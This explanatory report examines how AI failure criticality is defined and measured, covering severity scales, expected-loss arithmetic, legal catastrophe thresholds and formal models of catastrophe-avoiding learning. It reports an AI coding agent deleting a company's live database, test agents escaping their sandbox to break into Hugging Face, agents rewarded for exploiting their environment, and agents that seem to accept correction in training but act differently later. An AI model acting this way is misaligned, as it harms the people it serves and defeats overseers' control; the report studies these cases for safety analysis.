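# Criticality of AI system failures: how it is defined, measured and used to allocate safety effort

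## What makes a failure critical

Criticality is a judgment of how much depends on something not failing. For decades, engineers have judged the criticality of aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and railway signals to decide where the most careful design, testing and supervision should go. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Some AI systems now meet this definition, though many more do not, and the same underlying model is often used in both kinds.

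An online shop might run a software agent, which is a language model connected to tools, to answer customers' questions, pay refunds and change records in the shop's live database of current orders and accounts. The agent could misspell a customer's name, refund the wrong order or delete the database. All of these are failures, but few people would put equal effort into preventing each one.

A similar deletion happened in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident register. The chief executive said the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setting for testing changes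 (Chandler, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). The company eventually recovered its data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which also cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did.

### Failure and hazard

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes the definition of failure from an international software standard. Under that definition, a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. A fault in the software can cause the failure, and the fault results from an error, which may be a human action. If a programmer types 5000 instead of 50 for a refund limit in dollars, the typo is the error, the wrong number in the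 code is the fault, and the $5,000 refund the system then issues is the failure.

A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. According to Thomas (2013), a system-safety researcher at MIT, the definition must include the surroundings because the state leads to an accident only in combination with some set of worst-case conditions in the environment. If a shop's AI agent holds a password that can delete the database, the hazard exists even while the agent answers every customer correctly.

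Some failures are harmless, and a system can cause harm without failing in the ordinary sense. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case in which a computer controlled a reactor at a chemical plant. The requirement read, "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The computer had just opened a valve to let in more catalyst when a fault occurred. The system engineers had meant process variables such as temperature and pressure. The programmers had taken the phrase to mean software values such as the valve setting, so the program left the valve open, as they had designed it to, and the reactor overheated.

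Khlaaf sees this gap as a general problem. She argues that AI developers have tended to treat a system as safe if it does what its makers intended, while safety engineers also look for harm that the intent itself can cause. For example, the shop might tell its agent to refund anyone who reports a missing parcel. An agent that follows this instruction perfectly will pay every fraudster who learns of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes reliability engineering as also covering non-critical failures, such as the misspelled names, while safety engineering aims to keep harm minimal even when components fail.

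### How bad, how often, how stoppable

Three properties of a possible failure recur throughout the field. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the failure happened. Exposure is how often or how widely people or systems are in a position where the failure could harm them. Controllability is the chance that someone or something stops the harm once the failure has begun.

Severity, exposure and controllability come to AI largely from the car industry. According to documentation from No Magic, a maker of engineering software, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries or uncertain survival). It rates exposure from E0 (an incredibly unlikely driving situation) to E4 (injury could happen under most operating conditions). Controllability is whether the people involved can react in time to avoid the harm.

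For the shop, a misspelling has high exposure because one could occur in any conversation, but its severity is negligible. A wrong refund costs more, but staff may notice it the same day and ask the bank to reverse it. A deletion that finishes in nine seconds leaves no time for anyone to react, so its controllability is close to zero unless an automatic mechanism intervenes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same three factors to a frontier model. Google DeepMind had published an argument that one of its models was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not share. The outside reviewers found no criticality analysis in it, so they made their own. They rated severity at the highest level and exposure as substantial, because the model might be used inside a company whose products reach billions of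 people. Controllability looked limited because the behaviour would by definition be covert.

The three factors do not include the probability that the system fails. Exposure counts the occasions on which a failure would matter, not how many of them end in failure. Risk does include that probability. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how frequently harm occurs and how severe it is, so the term covers both rare, severe harms such as a reactor meltdown and more frequent, less severe ones such as a car crash.

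### The arithmetic of rare and frequent failures

Expected loss puts these quantities together. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a month, *p* the chance of a given failure in one conversation, *c* the chance that something stops the harm, and *s* the loss if nothing does. The expected loss per month is then

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*.

The numbers below are invented and based on 100,000 conversations a month. To keep the example simple, nothing stops any of the failures (*c* = 0).

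| Failure | Chance per conversation | Expected number a month | Loss each time | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled word | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | $0.05 | $100 |
| Wrong refund | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $40 | $4,000 |
| Live database deleted | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | $3,000,000 | $30,000 |

The deletion is 200,000 times rarer than the misspelling, but its average monthly cost is 300 times as high. Halving the number of misspellings would save the shop 50 dollars a month, while halving the chance of a deletion would save an average of 15,000 dollars a month. Yet a manager who watched the agent for a year would probably see about 24,000 misspellings and no deletions.

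A failure does not have to be rare to be important, however. In another invented example, the agent misstates the returns policy in one conversation out of a hundred, and each error costs the customer 40 dollars. These errors cost customers 40,000 dollars a month, more than the deletion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a minor risk may become intolerable at the scale of society once AI systems repeat it often enough.

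The least reliable input to the calculation is *p*. If the true chance of a deletion is one in 100 million, the expected loss drops to 3,000 dollars and wrong refunds matter more. A trial of 10,000 conversations would produce about 200 misspellings and ten wrong refunds, but even at the higher rate it would have roughly one chance in a thousand of showing a deletion, so its results would not distinguish the two rates. Khlaaf considers estimating such probabilities an open problem for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

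Criticality is useful partly because it can be estimated without knowing *p*, the probability of failure. The shop can know that a deletion would cost about three million dollars long before it knows how likely one is, and can work backwards to the reliability it needs. If it accepts an expected loss of 300 dollars a month from each kind of failure, misspellings may occur in six conversations out of a hundred, but deletions in only one out of a billion. The National Academies describe a gap of about the same size in real engineering. An error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, counts as excellent, while critical subsystems have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap.

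The other terms of the formula are often easier to change, and changing them can lower the expected loss without making the model less error-prone. A confirmation step that stops nine deletions in ten reduces the expected loss from 30,000 dollars to 3,000. Backups kept in a separate place might reduce the damage from three million dollars to 60,000, which would bring the expected loss to 600 dollars even without the confirmation step.

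### Systems, moments and decisions

People apply the word "critical" to objects of quite different kinds, and an answer about one does not settle the others.

People often use "critical" to describe a whole system. A shop's AI agent, including its tools and permissions, is critical to the extent that the business depends on it, and this affects how carefully engineers must build and test it.

"Critical" may also describe a single moment or action within the system's operation. Failures in nearly all of the agent's 100,000 conversations would do little harm, but one mistaken delete command could do serious damage. Single moments like this have caused severe losses in ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows machines. Shaw puts the estimated damage above five billion dollars and notes that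 the company had validated its last release of code but treated the new file as data. In August 2012 an erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument cite both cases to show that a single change can cause severe harm after passing through ordinary oversight, even when nobody conceals anything.

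Someone at the shop also has to approve the agent before it touches the database. Bloomfield and Rushby want the criticality of that decision assessed alongside the criticality of the system, based on how much harm could follow before anyone noticed that the decision was bad and whether the shop could recover. Mistakenly approving the agent for a week's trial on a copy of the database would do far less harm than mistakenly approving the same agent for launch on the live one. More critical decisions need more justification, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

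### The same model in different surroundings

A language model's failures can be judged critical only in the context of a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is meaningful only for a system together with its environment, because the hazards are in the environment. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Khlaaf applies the same reasoning to general-purpose models and calls for a separate risk assessment of each intended use.

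If the shop used its model to draft replies that a clerk reads before sending, a bad draft would waste a minute of the clerk's time. The same model connected to the live database can cause a three-million-dollar loss. Much of the damage at PocketOS came from the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the chief executive emphasized these more than the model's behaviour. The hosting company's interface let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had broad permissions across environments. Changing any one of these could have made the same mistake far less serious.

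A system's surroundings also change after the assessment. Shaw warns of mission creep, in which a successful product takes on new responsibilities, and argues that the required confidence should rise with them. If a shop deploys an agent to answer questions, then lets it handle refunds and later gives it database access, the shop has three different systems to assess, even if nobody has retrained the model.

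Engineers deal with all this through a functional safety assessment. The National Academies list eight steps, which for the shop would run roughly as follows:

1. Hazard analysis: find the states that could lead to harm, and their causes, such as a token with the power to delete.
2. Risk assessment: judge how likely and how serious each one is, and rank the safeguards accordingly.
3. Mitigation development: devise a safeguard for each risk, perhaps a confirmation step or a narrower token.
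4. Safety requirements: state exactly what each safeguard must do and how to test it.
5. Design and development: build the system to meet those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: check that the system meets its requirements and that it is in fact safe for its purpose.
7. Maintenance and monitoring: watch for anomalies and degradation once customers are using it.
8. Certification and documentation: record the evidence and every later change, and obtain a certificate where the law or the industry demands one.

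The early steps are especially important because a hazard missed in the first step gets no safeguard in the third and no test in the sixth. Bloomfield and Rushby, who divide the process somewhat differently, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, The Verge reports that PocketOS had not realized that the token allowed deletions.

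The assessment also needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable, which engineers call tolerable risk. This limit depends on context. The National Academies observe that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and military service. Laws and company policies sometimes set a numerical threshold for unacceptable harm, and engineering standards translate the required risk reduction into an integrity level, which specifies how reliable a safety function must be.

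### Why effort has to be rationed

The shop ranks failures because treating every one as critical would take too much work. If a reviewer needs one minute per conversation, reading all 100,000 takes about 1,670 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten people and would probably cost more than the agent saves. Reviewing only database changes and large refunds, say 500 a month, takes a little over eight hours.

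Specialist review is even scarcer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the external review of one from DeepMind took six people about one day a week for three months, or around four person-months. Shaw observes that the most nearly perfect software is seldom worth its price, because people can often handle or even ignore failures for less than it would cost to prevent them. In her account, the required confidence rises with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since people are less likely to notice a developing problem and step in when more is automated.

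Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that they need different methods of development and justification. A team therefore cannot reach the highest grades by doing more of what it already does. The methods behind aircraft software are fairly elementary, mostly code review, static analysis and testing, and they have worked. The National Academies calculate that, at the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But these methods are slow, and too expensive for a shop to use on minor failures such as spelling mistakes in its emails.

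Reserving review for critical tasks works only if those tasks are identified correctly. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, so a rule that assigned reviewers only to work labelled "production" would have missed it.

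## How much harm counts as catastrophic

A shop owner can decide alone that losing three million dollars would be critical. A legislature has to set one limit for every company the law covers, and a developer of general-purpose models has to set one without knowing what customers will build. The monetary limits that several legislatures and developers have set differ by a factor of at least two hundred. Crossing a limit can trigger a duty to report, stronger safeguards or a halt to development.

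### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

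- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An event therefore counts as catastrophic only if it does enough harm and involves certain kinds of conduct. The Act also excludes some harms, such as those from information that was already public in a similar form. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

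Catastrophic risk looks forward. For events that have already happened, the Act uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four cases:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
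4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An incident involving stolen weights or a loss of control qualifies if it results in a single injury, and deception can qualify without any injury. The Act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead only to property loss.

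New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions as California's law, in almost the same wording, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have reason to believe one has occurred (New York State Legislature, *A. 9449*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

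No finding in either text explains why the limit is 50 people and not 20 or 200, but bargaining at least partly shaped the limits. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its limit at "mass casualties" or 500 million dollars. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 in several ways to address opponents' concerns, including by folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

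### European law

The EU's AI Act has two comparable terms, neither with a numerical threshold. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which sorts systems by purpose.

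In the EU, a single death caused by an AI system is a serious incident, however the system caused it. In California, a single death counts only if it results from the theft of model weights or a loss of control, or is part of a much larger harm.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines according to the kind of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and its definition doesn't require any particular amount of damage. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the definition, which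 refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

### What developers mean by severe

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes published policies in which developers commit to stronger safeguards when a model's abilities could enable severe or catastrophic harm. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which the company has since rewritten several times, gave similar figures as examples but counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses specific catastrophic outcomes in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control,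 and the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one.

Google DeepMind has declined to set a threshold for severe harm. In 2025 its researchers described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and wrote that judging whether a particular harm is severe is "the purview of society". This position has some merit, because a company that sells a model has an interest in a high threshold and was not elected to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

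*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disagrees with DeepMind. It argues that, without a consensus in society, the company has to state what scale of harm its safety argument covers, because nobody can review a claim of safety until the claimed property is fully defined. The outside reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above one billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Their argument holds even if DeepMind is right about who should decide, because a developer can state which figure it used without claiming the authority to choose it for everyone. Since September 2025, a developer has also been able to use California's figure.

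In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The benchmark requires a probability as well as a severity, so a figure for deaths would meet only half of it. The scores cover companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

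The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill counts harm from one event or over any 12-month period.

| Definition | People | Money | Causal link | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Model materially contributes, through one of three kinds of conduct | Yes |
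| EU: serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No figure | Direct or indirect | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | No |
| OpenAI (2025): severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Not part of the definition | Not specified |
| Anthropic (2023): catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Model directly causes the harm, which would not otherwise happen | Not specified |
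| Google DeepMind (2025): severe harm | No figure | No figure | Not part of the definition | Refers to "incidents" |
| Meta: catastrophic outcomes | Set outcome by outcome | Set outcome by outcome | Model would substantially contribute | Depends on the outcome |
| DeepMind's external reviewers: severe harm | 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | Not part of the definition | Yes |
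| Future of Life Institute: catastrophic harm | At least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries | At least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | AI system causes the harm; no fault needed | No, any 12 months |

An accident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, so a policy designed for harms that kill thousands may not cover every risk the Act covers.

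The causal tests also vary in strictness. Suppose an attacker builds a weapon with help from a model, a textbook and a corrupt supplier. Under Anthropic's 2023 wording, the model's developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. California requires only that the model contributed materially, and in the EU an indirect contribution is enough. Industry tends to favour the narrower test. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety policies as most valuable for risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools already allow.

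### Three events measured against the definitions

The state laws could not have applied to the CrowdStrike outage or Knight Capital's trading loss, because neither involved a frontier model. The two cases still show where the laws' limits are if we suppose that an AI agent had made the same mistakes.

Shaw's figure for the CrowdStrike outage, more than five billion dollars, is well above California's one-billion threshold, and the reviewers of DeepMind's argument cite an estimate of two billion or more for the United Kingdom alone. A court would still have to decide whether cancelled flights and idle staff amount to a loss of property. The conduct test is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that sent out a bad update by mistake would not have helped to build a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. Under SB 53, such a mistake does not count as catastrophic, however much it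 costs. The reviewers warn that "mundane unreliability" of this kind could cause severe harm without any misalignment. In the EU the outage would probably qualify as serious harm to property, but the disruption is harder to call irreversible, since the affected companies restored their machines. The estimated damage is far below OpenAI's threshold, which is in the hundreds of billions.

Knight Capital's loss of over 460 million dollars in 45 minutes was less than half of California's one-billion-dollar limit. At that rate, the same software fault would have cost a billion dollars if it had taken roughly 98 minutes to stop. A limit on actual damage therefore measures controllability as well as severity, and a company that stays under it once through luck or a quick response may have a system just as dangerous as one that exceeds it. The limit also takes no account of the victim's size. The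 loss threatened Knight's survival, but a much larger bank could have absorbed it.

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test. The measured harm was small, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or published software, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. One news report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* says that the agents also compromised a customer at a second technology company.

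Yet OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the break-in was clear evidence that society does not know how to build such agents "fully safely".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the event under the state definitions, which Illinois also uses. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur. The fourth is deception, and Arnold and Llerena found every element of it open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to complete the task. The test measured hacking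 ability and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the event fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion more directly, arguing that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question, in this case deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Whether OpenAI had to report is therefore less settled than KQED suggests.

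The CrowdStrike outage was large enough to meet California's definition, but it didn't involve the kind of conduct the definition covers. The break-in involved an unsupervised cyberattack, which the definition does cover, but it did too little damage to qualify.

### Near misses, permanent losses and small harms

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, but a threshold based on damage excludes them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that during an earlier training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their intended tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If these episodes stayed inside OpenAI's systems and hurt nobody, no damage threshold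 would have brought them to a regulator's attention. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or signals a greater danger, until they have the information a report would provide.

Some losses do little damage at first but cannot be undone. If a thief copies the weights of a powerful model, the developer still has the original and may lose no money that day, but it can never be sure of recovering every copy. California's first category does not cover the theft until someone is injured. Arnold and Llerena would require a report of model theft or loss of control even if no harm resulted. The EU refers to irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, and the disruption must also be serious.

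Barrett and colleagues describe two views in the literature on whether loss of control counts as harm. One is that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself, whatever happens next, which would justify a report as soon as control is lost. The more common view is that it is a hazard, so a brief loss of control without injury is a near miss.

The third gap is small harms that add up. The shop's agent that misstated the returns policy cost customers 40,000 dollars a month, or 480,000 a year. If about 2,100 shops ran the same model with the same flaw, their customers would lose a billion dollars a year, though no single incident would cost more than 40 dollars. CrowdStrike's damage also consisted of modest losses, roughly 600 dollars per machine, and looks like one event only because one file caused all of it on the same day. Barrett and colleagues also describe forms of loss of control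 in which people gradually come to depend on AI systems over years. A single-incident rule cannot capture these at any threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's 12-month window would include harm that accumulates slowly, but an annual total partly measures a product's popularity. A product with a billion users reaches a billion dollars of harm if it costs each of them one dollar a year, even if they gain far more from using it. Investigators would also have to attribute thousands of minor losses to one model, which is much harder than tracing a single outage to a faulty file.

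### Bright lines and graded scales

The main argument for a fixed number is that a court can enforce it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published safety policy. It is hard to punish a company for crossing a threshold that is not clearly defined. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its policy required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of its policy but called the wording "ambiguous". Fixed numbers also make companies and states easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit lets people see when a company later weakens its standards.

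But a numerical threshold clarifies only the part of a definition it applies to. The dispute over Hugging Face was about the terms "deceptive techniques", "designed to elicit" and "materially increased", and had little to do with whether the damage exceeded a billion dollars. A more precise figure for deaths or money would not have resolved it.

Graded scales avoid treating an event just below a threshold as if nothing had happened. The EU Code's deadlines work this way to some extent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three grades based on the severity and persistence of the consequences, which are, from mildest to most severe, deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Existing definitions of loss of control fall at different points on such a scale. The EU Code's definition, under which control is lost once people can no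 longer reliably direct a model, arguably covers the Hugging Face break-in. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* does not, because it requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and Hugging Face shut the intrusion down.

A scale of severity and persistence would still place the break-in near the bottom, because it did little damage and ended within days. Nuclear regulators address this problem by scoring more than harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale runs from 1 to 7 and rates an event on its effects on people and the environment, on the plant's radiation barriers, and on the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident. An event that injures nobody and releases nothing can reach level 3 if enough of the protection failed. On a similar scale for AI, the break-in would score low for harm but much higher for failed protection. OpenAI's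 containment did not hold, and KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

More grades mean more boundaries to argue over and more reports to read. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a short report for a wide range of events and fuller disclosure for a narrow range of severe ones. A legislature could then keep a clear threshold for the heaviest duties and still learn about the events below it. California may move in that direction. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a September 2026 order from the governor told state agencies to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting by 16 November.

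## Formal definitions of catastrophe for systems that learn

Laws and company policies mostly define catastrophe by the size of the harm, which can be measured afterward. These definitions are little help for a system that learns by trial and error, because it normally learns that an action is bad by taking it. Since 2016 several researchers have tried to state mathematically what it would take for a learning system to avoid catastrophe from the start. They define catastrophe as a failure that must not happen even once, or that nobody can repair, without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars.

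Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a reward. An algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward in future. Standard theory assumes that good performance later can make up for early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2025) object in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

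### Christiano's model

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early model in *Learning with catastrophes*, which he wrote in 2016 and reposted in 2019. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. For the online shop's agent, an episode could be one conversation, and the transcript would include the customer's messages, the records the agent read and the commands it ran.

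During training the developer also has an oracle, which is any person or system, such as a quality-assurance analyst, that can decide whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so the shop could ask about a deletion that never happened and begin training before the agent served any customers. Once the agent is serving real customers, it cannot consult the oracle because nobody has time to review each action.

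The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The agent's observations were plausible, so the developer had a right to expect the agent to handle them.

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the live database because an employee labelled it as a test copy. Mislabelled databases are common enough that the agent should have checked, so the oracle should probably mark this transcript. The oracle might not mark an invented transcript in which all the company's logs, files and employees wrongly indicated that the database was a test copy.

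Christiano measures an algorithm by its probability of causing a catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs. Because the two measures are separate, higher reward cannot offset a small chance of catastrophe, as it could if the developer combined them into one score. An agent that refused every request would do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. The goal is to match the best of the policies in a given class that never make a catastrophic decision.

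With unlimited access to the oracle, Christiano shows that any competent learning algorithm can reach this target. Before each real episode, the developer "hardens" the agent with a loop:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The loop ends because the agent learns something from each catastrophic transcript. The number of corrections is at most the number of episodes plus the number of corrections the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

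The problem is step 1, because the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the world can respond to each action in only ten ways, far fewer than the number of things a real customer could type. There are then 10²⁰ possible sequences of responses. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check them all, or about 30 million years if the episode were one step longer.

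As a shortcut, Christiano suggested training a second agent, an adversary, that acts as the environment and earns a reward whenever it causes a catastrophe. The two agents play a fixed number of games before each real episode. If the adversary causes a catastrophe in any game, the transcript is added to the training data and the count starts again. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not work on its own, though developers now use forms of adversarial training on language models.

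A powerful system might also take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human oracle. Christiano proposes an oracle made up of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training, but the developer would still have to work out how to build it.

### When no policy is safe

The model assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges transcripts only by what happened, then for every outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a fire might destroy the shop's database while the agent is answering a question about shoe sizes. No policy prevents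 the fire, so the hardening loop would never finish.

Shah suggested that the developer could restrict what the environment can do, or that the oracle could judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. Another commenter replied that Christiano had already chosen the second option, since his oracle sees actions and looks for a bad decision. Shah agreed but thought this changed the goal. An oracle that does not blame the agent for the fire must decide whether the agent could have known that its actions would lead to harm, so the agent learns to avoid foreseeable catastrophes, but unforeseeable ones may still happen while it is acting.

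This narrower goal seems to me more sensible than the wider one for any real product, but it makes the definition depend on a judgment about foresight, and Christiano's post does not explain how to make that judgment.

The commenter added that it is more practical, because an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort looking for dangers and building defences against them, and would neglect its main task.

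Shah also asked whether training against catastrophes is necessary, since even a fairly weak agent that accepted human correction would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, a third commenter, answered that without such training a developer could end up with an agent that appears to accept correction on the training examples but acts differently after release. Shah accepted the point.

### Low-stakes decisions

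In 2021 Christiano was not quite sure how to formalise catastrophes, but he could define situations without them. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much damage, so that only average performance over a long period matters.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his condition with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change the total utility, assuming that the system decides well from then on. The delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a given one. Their product, ρ*k*, is therefore roughly the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. Over *T* decisions, the goal is a total utility within

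O(ρ*k*√*T*)

of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning a comparably capable model that acts as its developers intend. The O means "up to a constant factor", which the figures below set to one.

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps training on the decisions it faces. When its inputs change, it performs badly for a while and then adapts. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Mathematicians have proved this for convex problems, whose error surface is shaped like a bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano gave only informal reasons to expect a similar result for it.

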